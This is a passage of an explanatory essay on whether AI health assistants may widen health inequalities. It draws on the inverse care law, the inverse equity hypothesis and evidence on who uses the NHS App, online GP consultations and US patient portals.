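# Will AI health assistants benefit most the people who need them least?

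## What is the inverse care law, and how can a new service widen a gap?

The inverse care law is the observation that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner (GP, or family doctor) in a Welsh mining village, named it in *The Inverse Care Law*, a 1971 paper in the medical journal *The Lancet*. He was writing about doctors, surgeries and hospitals. Chatbots now answer medical questions for hundreds of millions of people, often for free, and it is still unclear whether they mostly help people who are ill and short of care or people who already had a good doctor.

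### What an AI health assistant is

An AI health assistant is a conversational AI system that answers the public's health questions. Someone can describe a rash or paste in a hospital letter, get a reply in ordinary language, and ask follow-up questions. Usually no clinician sees the exchange. That is the main difference from an online consultation, in which a patient sends a web form to a doctor's practice and the practice replies, and from telehealth, in which a clinician gives care by telephone or video.

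Many people ask a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, about their health. Companies also build products specifically for health. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI announced a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that answers draw on their own test results and habits. OpenAI says the space is intended for understanding results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance plans, not for diagnosis or treatment. A health service can also run its own assistant on its website or app and take responsibility for the answers.

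Gaps can start with the terms of a launch. In January 2026 OpenAI opened its ChatGPT health product to a small group of early users, excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users could connect medical records only in the United States, and Apple Health only on Apple devices. On 23 July OpenAI opened the product to American users aged 18 and over. By then more than 300 million people a week were bringing health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. People with years of test results in a connected hospital system can get a good deal out of such a product, but those who have seldom managed to see a doctor have little to connect and are more likely to use the assistant in place of a clinician than alongside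 one.

### What Tudor Hart claimed in 1971

Under Tudor Hart's inverse care law, the more a population needs good medical care, the less of it there tends to be. He adds that the effect is strongest where market forces have the most influence over medical care, and weaker where they have less. Market exposure matters for AI health assistants because companies such as OpenAI develop and sell them.

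Tudor Hart began by using death rates to measure need. In the valleys of Glamorgan and Monmouthshire, death rates were 128 per cent of the rate for England and Wales in 1934 and 131 per cent in 1968, so twenty years of the National Health Service (NHS) had not closed the gap. Around 1950, infant mortality was 37 per cent below the national average in professional families and 38 per cent above it in the families of unskilled manual workers.

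Tudor Hart then turned to the supply of care, using surveys by the researcher Ann Cartwright and her colleagues that compared general practice in middle-class and working-class areas. In mainly working-class areas, 80 per cent of surgeries dated from before 1900, compared with fewer than half in middle-class areas. Nearly five times as many GPs in middle-class areas could send patients to physiotherapy, and nearly twice as many held higher qualifications. Doctors' choices about where to work were making things worse. Between 1961 and 1967, the share of people in England and Wales living in areas short of GPs doubled from 17 to 34 per cent. Of the 169 new GPs who started work in these areas in the year to October 1969, 164 came from abroad. Tudor Hart concluded that doctors with a choice went to middle-class areas, leaving the places with the most illness to the doctors with the least choice.

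Tudor Hart admitted that his case was hard to prove with statistics. Most of the available figures counted how often people used services, and a high count can mean either that a group is sicker or that it is better served. The American researcher Martin Rein had used such counts to argue that the NHS had no real class gradient, since poorer people saw doctors more and got more referrals. Tudor Hart replied that poorer people also died younger, so one would expect them to need more care. He also noted that middle-class patients under 45 consulted 53 per cent less often than working-class patients, but those over 75 consulted 62 per cent more often. He interpreted this to mean that younger working-class patients went largely for administrative business, while the middle class got more medical care from each visit.

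A simple count of doctors did not show the problem in his own district either. Of 36 areas in the South Wales valleys, only 4 were officially short of GPs in January 1970. The word "good" in his first clause is therefore important. The valleys had doctors, but he feared they would lose them, and he thought that large patient lists and poor premises kept doctors in industrial areas from practising well.

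Tudor Hart supported the market clause more with argument than with measurement. He wrote that a free market in houses or shoes gives rich people too much and poor people too little, and he saw no reason for medicine to differ. The NHS had taken primary care out of the market in 1948 and moved care towards people who had gone without, though incompletely. He thought that without the NHS Britain would have looked more like the United States, but he did not compare the size of the gap in the two countries. Warren (2018), in *Julian Tudor Hart*, an obituary in the medical journal *BMJ*, describes him as a fierce critic of market forces who grew up in a communist medical family. The clause suited his politics, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to want evidence from elsewhere.

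Two of his other points limit what anyone should expect of a chatbot. He held that illness and death depend mainly on food, housing, work and education, with medical care a lesser influence, so even a perfectly shared assistant would leave most of the health gap in place. And taking price away did not abolish the law. English patients pay nothing to see a GP, yet the Health Foundation's *Tackling the inverse care law* (2022) found practices in more deprived areas relatively underfunded and short of doctors half a century later. (Deprivation here means an area's disadvantage in income, work, housing and similar conditions.)

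### The 2021 revision

Fifty years after the original paper, Cookson, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *The inverse care law re-examined*, distinguished two patterns. In almost all low- and middle-income countries, they found the one Tudor Hart described, in which disadvantaged people need more care but get less, and what they get is worse. In high-income countries, they found what they call a disproportionate care law, in which disadvantaged people receive more care than others, but the care is of lower quality and the extra amount falls short of their extra need.

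The revision largely resolves the old disagreement with Rein, because poorer people in a rich country can see doctors more often than anyone else and still be under-served.

Cookson and colleagues also widen the list of causes to include financial barriers and fragmented insurance. They add social differences in who seeks care, in what patients themselves contribute alongside it (they call this co-investment; time and effort would be examples), and in what the care costs people and how much it benefits them. A free chatbot removes the fee. It also avoids the mechanism Tudor Hart cared about most, since it doesn't depend on where doctors choose to work, and serving one more user doesn't take up a doctor's time. The other causes remain. People still have to think of asking, describe the problem well enough, and have the time and means to act on the answer.

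### Why equal use can be unfair

Need, uptake and benefit are separate quantities that are often confused. Need is how much illness a group has that care could help. Uptake is the share of the group that uses a service. Benefit is how much the service helps them. If one group has twice the illness of another and both see a doctor equally often, the sicker group gets half as much care per unit of need.

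*Socioeconomic inequalities in health care utilisation in Norway* examines whether 44,755 adults had used each kind of care in the past year. It reports a concentration index, which shows how use is spread across the income scale. Zero means an even spread, a negative number means poorer people use more, and a positive number means richer people use more. For hospital outpatient care the index was 0.00, so use was spread evenly. But poorer people were in worse health, and the researchers calculated that the index would have been −0.04 if use had followed need alone. The difference, 0.00 − (−0.04) = 0.04, measures how far use tilts towards richer people once need is taken into account.

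Private specialists illustrate the disproportionate care law even better. Poorer Norwegians were slightly more likely to have seen one, with an index of −0.01, but need alone would have put it at −0.06. Adjusted for need, the index is 0.05, which favours the rich. GP visits came out even.

In China, the older form of the law is visible even before adjusting for need. According to *Horizontal Inequity in Health Care Utilization among the Middle-Aged and Elderly*, 26.5 per cent of the richest fifth had used outpatient care in the previous month, against 18.2 per cent of the poorest fifth. The figures for having a hospital stay within a year were 17.3 and 8.9 per cent. Adjusting for need showed outpatient care to be skewed further toward the rich.

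One kind of care also does not necessarily make up for another. *Inequalities in utilisation of general practitioner and specialist services*, a study of nine European countries, found large inequalities in specialist care that GP visits did not offset, including among people with chronic diseases. Counts of chatbot conversations call for the same caution. If poorer people used AI health assistants more than richer people, it could mean that the assistants were reaching those in need, or equally that poorer people were settling for a chatbot because they could not get an appointment.

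### Why the better-off usually go first

The inverse equity hypothesis, which the epidemiologist Cesar Victora and colleagues put forward in 2000, concerns how the gap in health care changes when something new and useful arrives. As quoted in *Building capacity for health equity analysis in the WHO South-East Asia Region*, it holds that new health programmes without a deliberate focus on equity "will initially reach those of higher socioeconomic status" and the poor only later. The gap grows at first, then shrinks as poorer people gain access and richer people run out of room to improve.

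In *The Inverse Equity Hypothesis*, Victora, Joseph and colleagues (2017) tested this on births in health facilities. They used 286 national surveys carried out between 1993 and 2015 in 89 low- and middle-income countries. They divided each country's households into five equal groups by wealth and compared the share of births in each group that took place in a facility. Their index of the gap's shape is positive when the richest group has pulled ahead of the rest ("top inequality") and negative when the poorest group has fallen behind the rest ("bottom inequality").

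The results fitted the expected pattern. In countries where few births took place in health facilities, the richest fifth was far ahead of the rest. Once national coverage reached 60 per cent, the poorest fifth usually trailed everyone else. The difference in percentage points was widest when coverage was around half. The authors conclude that top inequality calls for removing whatever is holding back most of the population, while bottom inequality calls for a programme aimed at the people left out.

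The gap between rich and poor depends partly on arithmetic, because overall coverage limits how wide it can be. If half of a population is rich and half poor, the gap can reach 100 percentage points only when overall coverage is 50 per cent. At 90 per cent coverage it cannot exceed 20 points, with all of the rich and 80 per cent of the poor covered. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, calculated these limits and compared them with data from 43 countries. Gaps in skilled help at birth were rather close to the maximum, while gaps in childhood immunisation were well below it. A wide gap is therefore possible at middling coverage but not inevitable, and immunisation shows that a service can spread with much less inequality than the worst case.

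They also warn that a pattern across countries at one time need not describe what happens within a country over time. Brazil is one country that did move from top to bottom inequality. *Measurement of social inequalities in health* reports that in 2006 the richest two fifths of Brazilian women were well ahead in having six or more antenatal visits, but by 2013 only the poorest women were markedly behind.

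The hypothesis does not depend on patients paying. In the UK, GPs received bonuses for managing chronic disease and patients paid nothing, yet early analyses suggested that better-off people benefited first, according to *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*. Researchers believe the differences shrank in later years.

The hypothesis gives no timetable for when poorer groups will catch up in using AI health assistants. Facility births and antenatal visits stay much the same from one decade to the next, so latecomers have something fixed to catch up with, but an AI assistant can gain new functions every few months. If the better-off have moved on to a version that reads their medical records by the time the poorest fifth begins using a plain chatbot, the early phase starts over.

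### When the intervention makes the gap

An intervention-generated inequality is public health researchers' term for what happens when a helpful measure leaves a population less equal. This can happen even when everybody gains, if the people who started ahead gain most.

In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues gathered systematic reviews of measures outside health care in high-income countries and found 12 that reported effects by social position. Media campaigns against smoking widened the gap, based on 18 underlying studies, and so did workplace smoking bans. Measures that changed people's circumstances tended to narrow it, such as reorganising work to give employees more control and handing things out free. Raising the price of tobacco mostly narrowed it too.

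The clearest comparison in their material is between three ways of getting women to take folic acid, a vitamin taken around conception to prevent birth defects. A national media campaign increased inequality in who took it. A campaign with an added component for a target group made no difference to the gap. Giving the supplements away reduced it. Each result comes from a single study.

Lorenc and colleagues distinguish "upstream" measures, which alter prices, rules or working conditions, from "downstream" ones, which inform or persuade individuals and rely on them to act. Downstream measures seem more likely to widen gaps. They call this tentative, since their search was deliberately limited and many kinds of intervention had no data. Their results also include exceptions among upstream measures. Workplace smoking bans widened the gap, and tobacco prices narrowed differences by income and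 occupation but widened them by education. A later and larger overview, *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, drew on 29 reviews and 150 studies and also found mixed results. Food subsidies and immunisation narrowed gaps, some policies had no effect, and some appeared to widen gaps.

By this division, an AI health assistant is a downstream measure, because it gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Unlike a media campaign, though, it can answer follow-up questions and rephrase its answers for someone who reads with difficulty. Individual and group teaching, which is closer to a conversation, did better than campaigns in the same collection. Home safety education for parents either left the gap unchanged or narrowed it, but some of those programmes also handed out safety equipment, which may account for the result.

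Veinot, Mitchell and Ancker (2018), in *Good intentions are not enough*, extended the argument to health informatics, meaning computer systems for patients and clinicians. They warn that such systems risk benefiting people who are already advantaged more than others. Their model, as *mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* summarises it, places the risk at four stages. People differ in access (for instance, whether they have a suitable phone and connection), uptake (whether they start using the tool) and adherence (whether they keep using it). The tool may also be less effective for some users than for others. A loss at one stage carries over into the next.

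Device ownership is therefore weak evidence of who will benefit from a new service. *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health*, a review of the research up to 2018, found that disadvantaged people's access to technology is often unstable and that equal access does not guarantee equal use. In many of the studies it covers, inequality rose after a new technology was introduced.

In fairness, existing services are unequal too. *Digital health interventions for promoting adults lifestyle behaviors* describes gaps in medication, vaccination, mental health care and face-to-face health education, and says digital services could in theory do better because they are not tied to a place or to opening hours. An AI health assistant should be compared with what its users would otherwise have done, which might be a prompt visit to a GP, a web search or nothing at all. An average over all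 users will not reveal these differences. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of health research, reminds its authors that average results hide differences between populations.

### The same gap, measured differently

Whether a gap is growing can depend on how we measure it. The absolute gap is the difference between two groups' rates in percentage points, and the relative gap is the ratio of those rates. Suppose an assistant spreads through a population that is half better off and half worse off.

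| Stage | Better-off users | Worse-off users | Absolute gap | Ratio of users | Ratio of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Late | 95% | 80% | 15 points | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Between the early and middle stages, the absolute gap more than doubles, while the ratio falls from 4 to 2.3. A critic can correctly cite the wider gap to argue that the assistant is increasing inequality, and its maker can correctly cite the lower ratio to argue that access is becoming more equal.

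The last column compares the people who do not use the assistant, dividing the worse-off group's rate by the better-off group's. Early on, 95 per cent of the worse-off and 80 per cent of the better-off go without, a ratio of 1.2. At the end the figures are 20 and 5 per cent, a ratio of 4. Relative inequality therefore rises steadily when measured by non-use, although it falls steadily when measured by use. Houweling and colleagues found a similar discrepancy in real data. Poor women in Brazil were over 20 times more likely than rich women to give birth without a skilled attendant, but the ratio for having an attendant was only 1.38 because most births there did have one.

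The largest possible gap also differs between stages. When overall use is 12.5 per cent, as in the early stage, or 87.5 per cent, as in the late stage, the gap between two equal halves of the population cannot exceed 25 points. The 15-point gap in those stages is therefore 60 per cent of the maximum, while the 40-point gap in the middle stage is only 40 per cent of a possible 100 points. By this measure, the middle stage is the most equal of the three.

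Houweling and colleagues recommend reading both measures alongside the overall level, and they are most comfortable comparing populations whose levels are similar. Skilled attendance at birth was about 55 per cent in both Malawi and Peru, but the gap between rich and poor was 23 points in Malawi and 60 in Peru, so Malawi was plainly doing better. For AI health assistants, it makes sense to ask for the rates among the better-off and the worse-off before accepting any summary of them. The same 15-point gap could mean that 95 per cent of the worse-off and 80 per cent of the better-off get no help from the assistant, or that the figures are 20 and 5 per cent.

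Even the full table covers only uptake. Suppose that in the late stage 90 per cent of the better-off users and 60 per cent of the worse-off users manage to act on what the assistant tells them. Then 85.5 per cent of the better-off half and 48 per cent of the worse-off half benefit, a gap of 37.5 points, even though the gap in uptake had narrowed to 15. But if the worse-off users had no doctor to ask and the better-off users did, the gain per user may be larger among the worse-off, and a large enough difference would outweigh their lower uptake.

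## Who took up online consultations and patient portals?

Health services introduced online consultations and patient portals well before chatbots began answering health questions. Patients in many countries can now ask for care through an online consultation or use a portal, a website or app where they see their records and results, message clinicians and book care. Looking at who took up these services gives an early idea of who might gain from AI health assistants. England is a good place to start because the NHS charges nothing for its app or for GP care. If poorer patients use the app less, the price of care cannot be the reason, although a phone and a data plan still cost money.

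### The NHS App and deprivation

The NHS App opened in 2019 to anyone aged 13 or over registered with a GP practice in England. It lets people read their GP record, order repeat prescriptions and, at some practices, book appointments. Joe Zhang of Imperial College London and colleagues studied a year of usage data, up to October 2022, from 6,356 practices. They compared it with the age, ethnicity, illnesses and prescriptions of each practice's patients, and with a deprivation index that covers income, work, education, health, crime, housing and surroundings. By the end of that year, more than 37 million people, 67.9 per cent of the population, had activated the app, according to HTN's *Digital uptake of the NHS App and online primary care services* (2023). The figure for online primary care services was 61.9 per cent.

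Practices with more patients from the two most deprived fifths of the population had lower activation of both services, even after the researchers allowed for the other factors. The University of Exeter's *Urgent work needed to tackle “substantial” digital health inequality, study recommends* reports their estimate that this association accounts for 4.27 million people without the app. That is about a quarter of the roughly 17 million people who had not activated it at the time. The estimate comes from a statistical model, not a count of individuals, and does not prove that poverty kept anyone from using the app.

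Activation was higher in practices with more heart failure and chronic lung disease. It was lower in practices with more dementia and mental illness, and in those with more patients aged 76 to 85. Practices with more Black and Asian patients also had lower activation, but HTN notes that these differences were not statistically significant.

These data describe practices, so they can show only a limited amount about individual patients. Suppose 75 per cent of patients activate the app at a practice in a rich area and 60 per cent at a practice in a poor one. Poorer patients may be less inclined to use the app. But the second practice may never have mentioned it, in which case its better-off patients are missing out too.

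Activation is also a weak measure of use. During the pandemic the app began to carry the COVID Pass, which showed vaccination status. *Evaluating the national rollout of the NHS App in England* (Greaves, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) links the pass to a fourfold rise in downloads. Someone who installed the app to show the pass for a flight counts as activated, even if they never looked at a test result.

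KC, Papoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Use of a Patient Portal Across Sociodemographic Groups*, went further by measuring what people did in the app. They calculated weekly rates of five actions per 1,000 patients at 6,386 practices from March 2020 to June 2022. The table gives their comparisons, which hold the practices' other characteristics constant. The deprivation column compares the most deprived fifth of practices with the least deprived fifth. Each of the other columns compares the quarter of practices where a group made up the largest share of patients with the quarter where it made up the smallest.

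| Action in the app | More deprived | More White patients | More patients aged 15 to 34 | More long-term illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | −34% | +2% | +3% | −4% |
| Logging in | −35% | +9% | +6% | −2% |
| Viewing the record | −32% | +29% | +2% | +6% |
| Booking an appointment | −40% | +14% | +47% | −20% |
| Ordering a prescription | −10% | +130% | −15% | +18% |

Fewer people in deprived areas registered for the app, but the gap was about the same size for logging in and viewing records, so those who registered seem to have opened it about as often as anyone else. They ordered prescriptions more often per registration, as one would expect of people in worse health. The ethnic gap, by contrast, appeared mostly after registration. Practices with many White patients had hardly more registrations than the rest, but their patients ordered more than twice as many prescriptions through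 the app.

Differences in appointment booking probably have more to do with practices than with patients. Bookings were 46 per cent lower in the second least deprived fifth of practices than in the least deprived, a larger shortfall than in the most deprived fifth. If poverty were putting patients off, the shortfall should grow steadily with deprivation. Bookings were also rare, at 1.8 million against 448 million log-ins. Patients can book only if their practice has switched the function on, and Greaves and colleagues reproduce a patient's screen on which it was unavailable.

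Estimates of the deprivation gap vary. Greaves and colleagues put the shortfall in registrations at 25 per cent, and it has probably shrunk since the pandemic. Log-in rates rose most in the most deprived areas between the last quarter of 2021 and the last quarter of 2024. By then, the most deprived practices still had 27 per cent fewer log-ins per patient than the least deprived (612 per 1,000 patients, compared with 835). This is roughly what the inverse equity hypothesis predicts, though the most deprived areas had not caught up after five years.

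It is harder to tell what has happened since, because NHS England's list of measures for the NHS App includes none by deprivation or ethnicity. According to its *NHS App Management Information* (2026), 39.3 million people had a registered account at the end of September 2026, and 16.7 million logged in that month. Only 29 million had logged in over the previous year, so about a quarter of accounts were idle. Registered users had grown by 7 per cent in a year, monthly users by 24 per cent and log-in sessions by 45 per cent, so most of the growth in use came from people who already had accounts. NHS England has begun to publish users' ages, and people aged 51 to 70 made up 37 per cent of those who logged in, the largest share of any age group.

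### Knowing about a service and using it

Patients need to know a service exists before they can decide whether to use it. *Online and telephone access to general practice* (Bryce, O'Connell and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 14,694 patients of 43 West Midlands practices between February and June 2019. All the practices offered online booking and online repeat prescriptions, so differences between patients could not come from a missing service.

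| Service | Had heard of it | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| Any online service | 61% | 30% |
| Booking appointments online | 54% | 21% |
| Ordering repeat prescriptions online | 50% | 22% |
| Reading the medical record online | 23% | 8% |
| Telephone consultation | 56% | 37% |

Almost half of the patients did not know that they could book online. Women, people with higher qualifications, people with a long-term condition and frequent visitors to the GP were more likely to know. Daily internet use had the strongest association with online booking, at about 15 times the odds. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Very frequent GP visits were associated with about 11 times the odds. Both estimates are rough, with a range of 7 to 33 for internet use.

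Deprivation mattered less in this survey than in the national data. Patients of practices in less deprived areas were a little more likely to know about online booking, but the difference in use could have been due to chance. The survey was poorly suited to detecting a difference in use, because it measured deprivation only by the practice's location and only 19 per cent of patients replied. Of those who did, 45 per cent were 65 or over, compared with 19 per cent of the region's population.

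*Investigating Patient Use and Experience of Online Appointment Booking in Primary Care* compares individual patients and finds a strong gradient by deprivation. The odds of using online booking were 0.65 times as high for the most deprived patients as for the least deprived. Age made little difference up to 65, but awareness and use both fell steeply after 75. Patients from every ethnic minority were less likely than White patients to know about online booking. Black patients and those in the "Other" group were also less likely to use it, but Asian patients and those of mixed ethnicity were somewhat more likely to.

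An online consultation takes more effort than booking, since patients have to describe their problem in writing. In a 2022 briefing, the Health Foundation studied 146 English practices that used a system called askmyGP and had 1.35 million patients. Patients made 7.5 million requests for care between March 2019 and September 2021. The share made online rose from 60 per cent in June 2019 to 70 per cent just before the pandemic, while total demand hardly changed. In 2021 the online share was 72 per cent. Patients who telephoned or walked in did not seem to be worse off, because the practices kept those routes open and matched the type of appointment to the patient.

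That is the most encouraging evidence from England, but these practices had chosen a digital-first system, so they were probably readier than most to make it work. The briefing also counts requests, so a patient who sent ten forms is counted ten times and one who gave up before making a request is not counted.

Fonseca, MacKenna and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Online Consultation Systems or Remote Consulting in England*, searched the records of more than 53 million patients, mainly from 2019 and 2020, for codes that staff enter after an online contact. In the part of the data that allowed it, they compared 1.1 million patients with such a code with 17.2 million who had consulted a GP in any way. The online group was younger, more often female and less deprived, with 15.7 per cent from the most deprived areas, against 20 per cent of GP patients generally.

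The comparison is with people who already see a GP, which partly accounts for need. However, the codes depend on what staff choose to record. In December 2020 the median practice had 0.9 online consultation codes per 1,000 patients, and the top tenth had at least 36. Some of the social gap may therefore reflect the location of practices that adopted these systems or recorded their use diligently.

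Online contact with GP practices has become common. English law has required every practice to provide an online consultation system since October 2021. Digital Health's *More than half of patients report easy GP access through NHS App* (2026) reports that, in the national GP Patient Survey, the share of patients whose last contact with their practice was online rose from 16.8 per cent in 2024 to 22.4 per cent in 2025 and 30.8 per cent in 2026. The Health Foundation's *Beyond the ‘8am scramble’* (2026) reports that 79 per cent had used some online GP service, up from 69 per cent in 2024. Patients in deprived areas, disabled patients and some ethnic minorities reported worse experiences of general practice.

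These figures may well be too high for the population as a whole. Ipsos' *2026 GP Patient Survey results released* (2026) gives a response rate of 22.1 per cent, and 87 per cent of those who replied did so online. People who answer a survey online are likely to be comfortable contacting a doctor online too.

### American portals: the offer, the log-in and the use

In the United States, patients normally get a portal through a particular doctor, hospital or insurer, so people can miss out because they are not offered access. The Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS) asks about offers separately from use. In 2024, 77 per cent of adults said that a clinician or insurer had offered them online access to their records, and 65 per cent had received an offer and logged in during the past year. *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine,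 2025) gives the equivalent figures for 2014 as 42 and 25 per cent.

Among people who were offered a portal, the share who logged in rose from about 60 per cent to 84 per cent in ten years. Of the 35 per cent who had not used a portal in 2024, about two thirds said they had not been offered one. Some may have overlooked or forgotten an offer, since the survey relies on memory. Only 27 per cent of the people approached took part.

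Richwine's brief does not divide the 2024 results by race or income. The fullest recent breakdown, *Patient Factors Associated With the Use of Online Portal Health Information* (Maini, Gilotra and Sadigh, 2025), uses the 2022 survey. It analysed 5,958 adults, examining who was offered portal access and who used a portal. The table shows the differences in percentage points. Raw gaps compare the two groups directly. Adjusted gaps hold the other characteristics constant and, for use, also whether the person had an offer and whether a clinician had encouraged them. "Unclear" marks differences that chance could explain.

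| Group compared | Offer, raw | Offer, adjusted | Use, raw | Use, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic vs non-Hispanic | −15 | −7 | −15 | −3 (unclear) |
| Black vs White | −4 (unclear) | 0 (unclear) | −11 | −2 (unclear) |
| College degree vs none | +17 | +7 | +26 | +7 |
| Income $50,000 or more vs less | +18 | +7 | +24 | +5 (unclear) |
| Insured vs uninsured | +24 | +11 | +25 | −1 (unclear) |
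| Over 65 vs 18 to 40 | +6 | +1 (unclear) | −10 | −3 (unclear) |
| City vs rural | +2 (unclear) | +1 (unclear) | +10 | +7 |

Some gaps in portal use arise when portals are offered, and others arise afterwards. Hispanic and uninsured people received fewer offers, and their gap in use was no wider than their gap in offers. Older people received slightly more offers than young adults but used portals less. The gap for rural patients also arose after the offer. Education made a difference at both steps, and among people with the same offer and encouragement, use was still 7 points higher for those with a degree.

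In this survey, Black patients were offered portals nearly as often as White patients, but their rate of portal use was 11 percentage points lower. Most of that gap disappears after adjusting for income, education, encouragement and other factors. Two groups can still be unequally served when the adjusted gap is near zero, because a patient who has no portal for lack of an offer still has none after the adjustment accounts for it.

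Earlier federal figures, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Black, Hispanic patients less likely to use patient portals*, showed that about half of White patients used portals in 2019 and 2020, compared with about a third of Black and Hispanic patients. White patients were also more likely to be offered one.

Whether patients are offered online access to their records also depends on their healthcare provider. Small, rural or independent American hospitals are less likely to let patients view, download and send on their records, according to federal data reported by TechTarget. So are organisations that buy their software from smaller companies. This is close to what Tudor Hart described, since facilities are weaker where patients have fewer alternatives. This unequal access also matters for any AI health assistant that works from a user's medical records. In 2024, only 7 per cent of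 American adults had ever used an app to combine records from different portals.

Use of particular functions also differs by language and race. The systematic review *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes one study in which 33 per cent of Black patients looked at their laboratory results online after release, compared with 51 per cent of White and 58 per cent of Asian patients. In another study, White, English-speaking and privately insured patients were the most likely to open results within a day. A review of portals for cancer patients, *Digital Health Portals for Individuals Living With or Beyond Cancer*, includes a study in which Black and Hispanic patients sent clinicians fewer messages than White patients, and another in which rural patients emailed clinicians less than urban patients did. Many of these studies come from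 single hospital systems, so their percentages are not national figures.

Researchers disagree about whether gaps in digital health are closing in the United States, partly because they measure different steps. *Monitoring Digital Health Equity Across the Digital Front Door* (Rayan and Kimiagari, 2026) tracked broadband, portal offers and patients' use of health technology from 2017 to 2020. Educational gaps widened for broadband and offers but narrowed for use. *Patient Portal Activation Disparities by Ward, Census Tract, and Zip Code* cites a national comparison covering 2019 to 2022, in which gaps by income, education and age stayed the same or widened even though overall portal access grew strongly.

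### Is low use a choice?

Some people would rather phone, and their preference certainly explains part of the gap in uptake. That part is less troubling than a gap that shuts people out. Before the pandemic, Americans without a portal most often said they preferred to see someone in person or saw no need for a portal, according to research cited by Maini and colleagues. In a poll of the British public reported in Clinical Services Journal's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern*, 55 per cent preferred to make appointments online, so a large minority did not choose that option.

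However, people who have not heard of a service have not chosen to reject it. Nearly half of the West Midlands patients had not heard of online booking, and most Americans without a portal did not recall being offered one. Asian patients in England know less about online booking than White patients but use it somewhat more, which suggests that they do not dislike it. Better information would probably have raised their use further.

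Encouragement offers a further, though imperfect, test of whether non-users have a firm preference against portals. In 2024, 87 per cent of Americans who were offered access to a portal and encouraged by a clinician to use it logged in, compared with 57 per cent of those offered access without encouragement. Among those who logged in, 82 per cent of the encouraged group read their clinician's notes, compared with 57 per cent of the others. Part of the difference must arise because clinicians tend to encourage patients who already seem likely to use a portal. Selection alone is unlikely to explain it, though, since Maini and colleagues found a 20-point difference after allowing for education, income and health. If a nurse's encouragement changes what people do, their earlier non-use was not a very firm preference.

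People may also prefer the telephone because they struggle with forms, and they would sincerely report that preference in a survey. In Bryce's survey, 85 per cent of people knew about practice websites, but only 42 per cent had ever looked at one. In the American data, people who felt confident filling in medical forms were 17 percentage points more likely to use a portal, before any adjustment.

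How much this matters depends on what happens to people who stay offline. In England, they do not seem to be worse off on average. In the 2026 GP Patient Survey, 57 per cent of patients found it easy to reach their practice by phone, 58 per cent through its website and 54 per cent through the NHS App. The Health Foundation also notes that phoning had become easier since 2024, when the figure was 50 per cent, perhaps because online contact eased demand on the phone lines.

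### Are the heavy users the people in need?

The second objection is that online services may be reaching ill people even if they miss poor ones, and there is good evidence for this. In the West Midlands, people with long-term conditions were more likely to have used online booking and much more likely to have read their records. Fonseca and colleagues found that patients with a history of asthma, depression or atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) had 12 to 14 per cent higher odds of an online consultation than other GP patients of the same age and sex. In the United States, 69 per cent of people with a chronic condition and 76 per cent of those with a recent cancer diagnosis used a portal in 2024, compared with 65 per cent of all adults.

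The American figures also suggest that people with a chronic condition used portals more because more of them were offered one. Of those with a condition, 81 per cent had an offer, and about 85 per cent of those with an offer logged in, almost exactly the rate for everyone offered a portal. Maini and colleagues found the same in 2022, when having a medical condition raised the chance of an offer by 10 points but made no clear difference to use after that. The most likely explanation is that ill people see clinicians more often, and clinicians offer the portals. Ill people who seldom see a clinician, the group the inverse care law describes, miss the offer. People can open a public chatbot, by contrast, without an offer from a clinician.

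Illness raises use and deprivation lowers it, but deprived people are more often ill. Studying each separately cannot show how someone who is both ill and deprived will use these services. KC and colleagues adjusted for the share of patients with long-term conditions and still found about a third fewer registrations at the most deprived practices. Some functions were used more where more patients were ill, including prescription ordering, but this did not close the gap. Practices with more dementia and mental illness, however, had lower activation.

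Paddison (2022), in *Digital and remote primary care*, used the 2020/21 GP Patient Survey to study people with several disadvantages at once. Among Asian or Black patients who were disabled and gave at least 50 hours of unpaid care a week, 4 per cent had tried to book a GP appointment online, compared with 19 per cent of young, White, healthy people in full-time work. The first group had only 61 members, so 4 per cent means two or three people, and the two groups differ in too many ways to say which disadvantage mattered most. Still, this is one of the few studies of combined disadvantage, and its result fits those of the larger studies.

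Paddison calls the pattern a "digital inverse care law". That seems fair for poorer patients and the very old, but less so for people with physical long-term conditions who are already in regular contact with a doctor. They are among the neediest patients, and they use online services more than most. The result in England looks more like the disproportionate care law, because people with greater need do use these services more, but better-off patients use them more than poorer patients with the same need.

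### What is known about effects on health

There is little evidence on whether using these services benefits patients. KC and colleagues cite earlier research in which access to records improved patients' safety, their knowledge of their disease and how reliably they took their medicines, but they add that the effect on health inequalities is less well understood. In the national evaluation of the NHS App, Greaves and colleagues could not run an experiment or link an individual's use of the app to that person's later care. They compared app use with patients' experience at the same practices and found mixed results. They recommend studies that follow individuals over time.

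Without such studies, it is uncertain how much the gap in uptake harms anyone. Patients who don't log in may see a worrying result late, or they may order a prescription by phone and get the same medicine. Ordering by phone takes extra time, which matters to someone on hourly pay but would hardly affect death rates. The prescription figures are mildly reassuring because the gap by deprivation was smallest for a function where a missed step could directly interrupt treatment.

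Other people's use of online services could also help or harm patients who never go online. Paddison warns that quick online appointments for minor complaints could squeeze out sicker patients, because the same overstretched doctors handle every request. Zhang, by contrast, told the University of Exeter that inequality was "not necessarily a reason to decelerate", because digital services might save money that the NHS could spend on the people they leave out. The askmyGP briefing comes closest to testing these claims. It supports Zhang on access, but it tracked requests for care, not whether patients got better.

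## Who took up telephone and video appointments?

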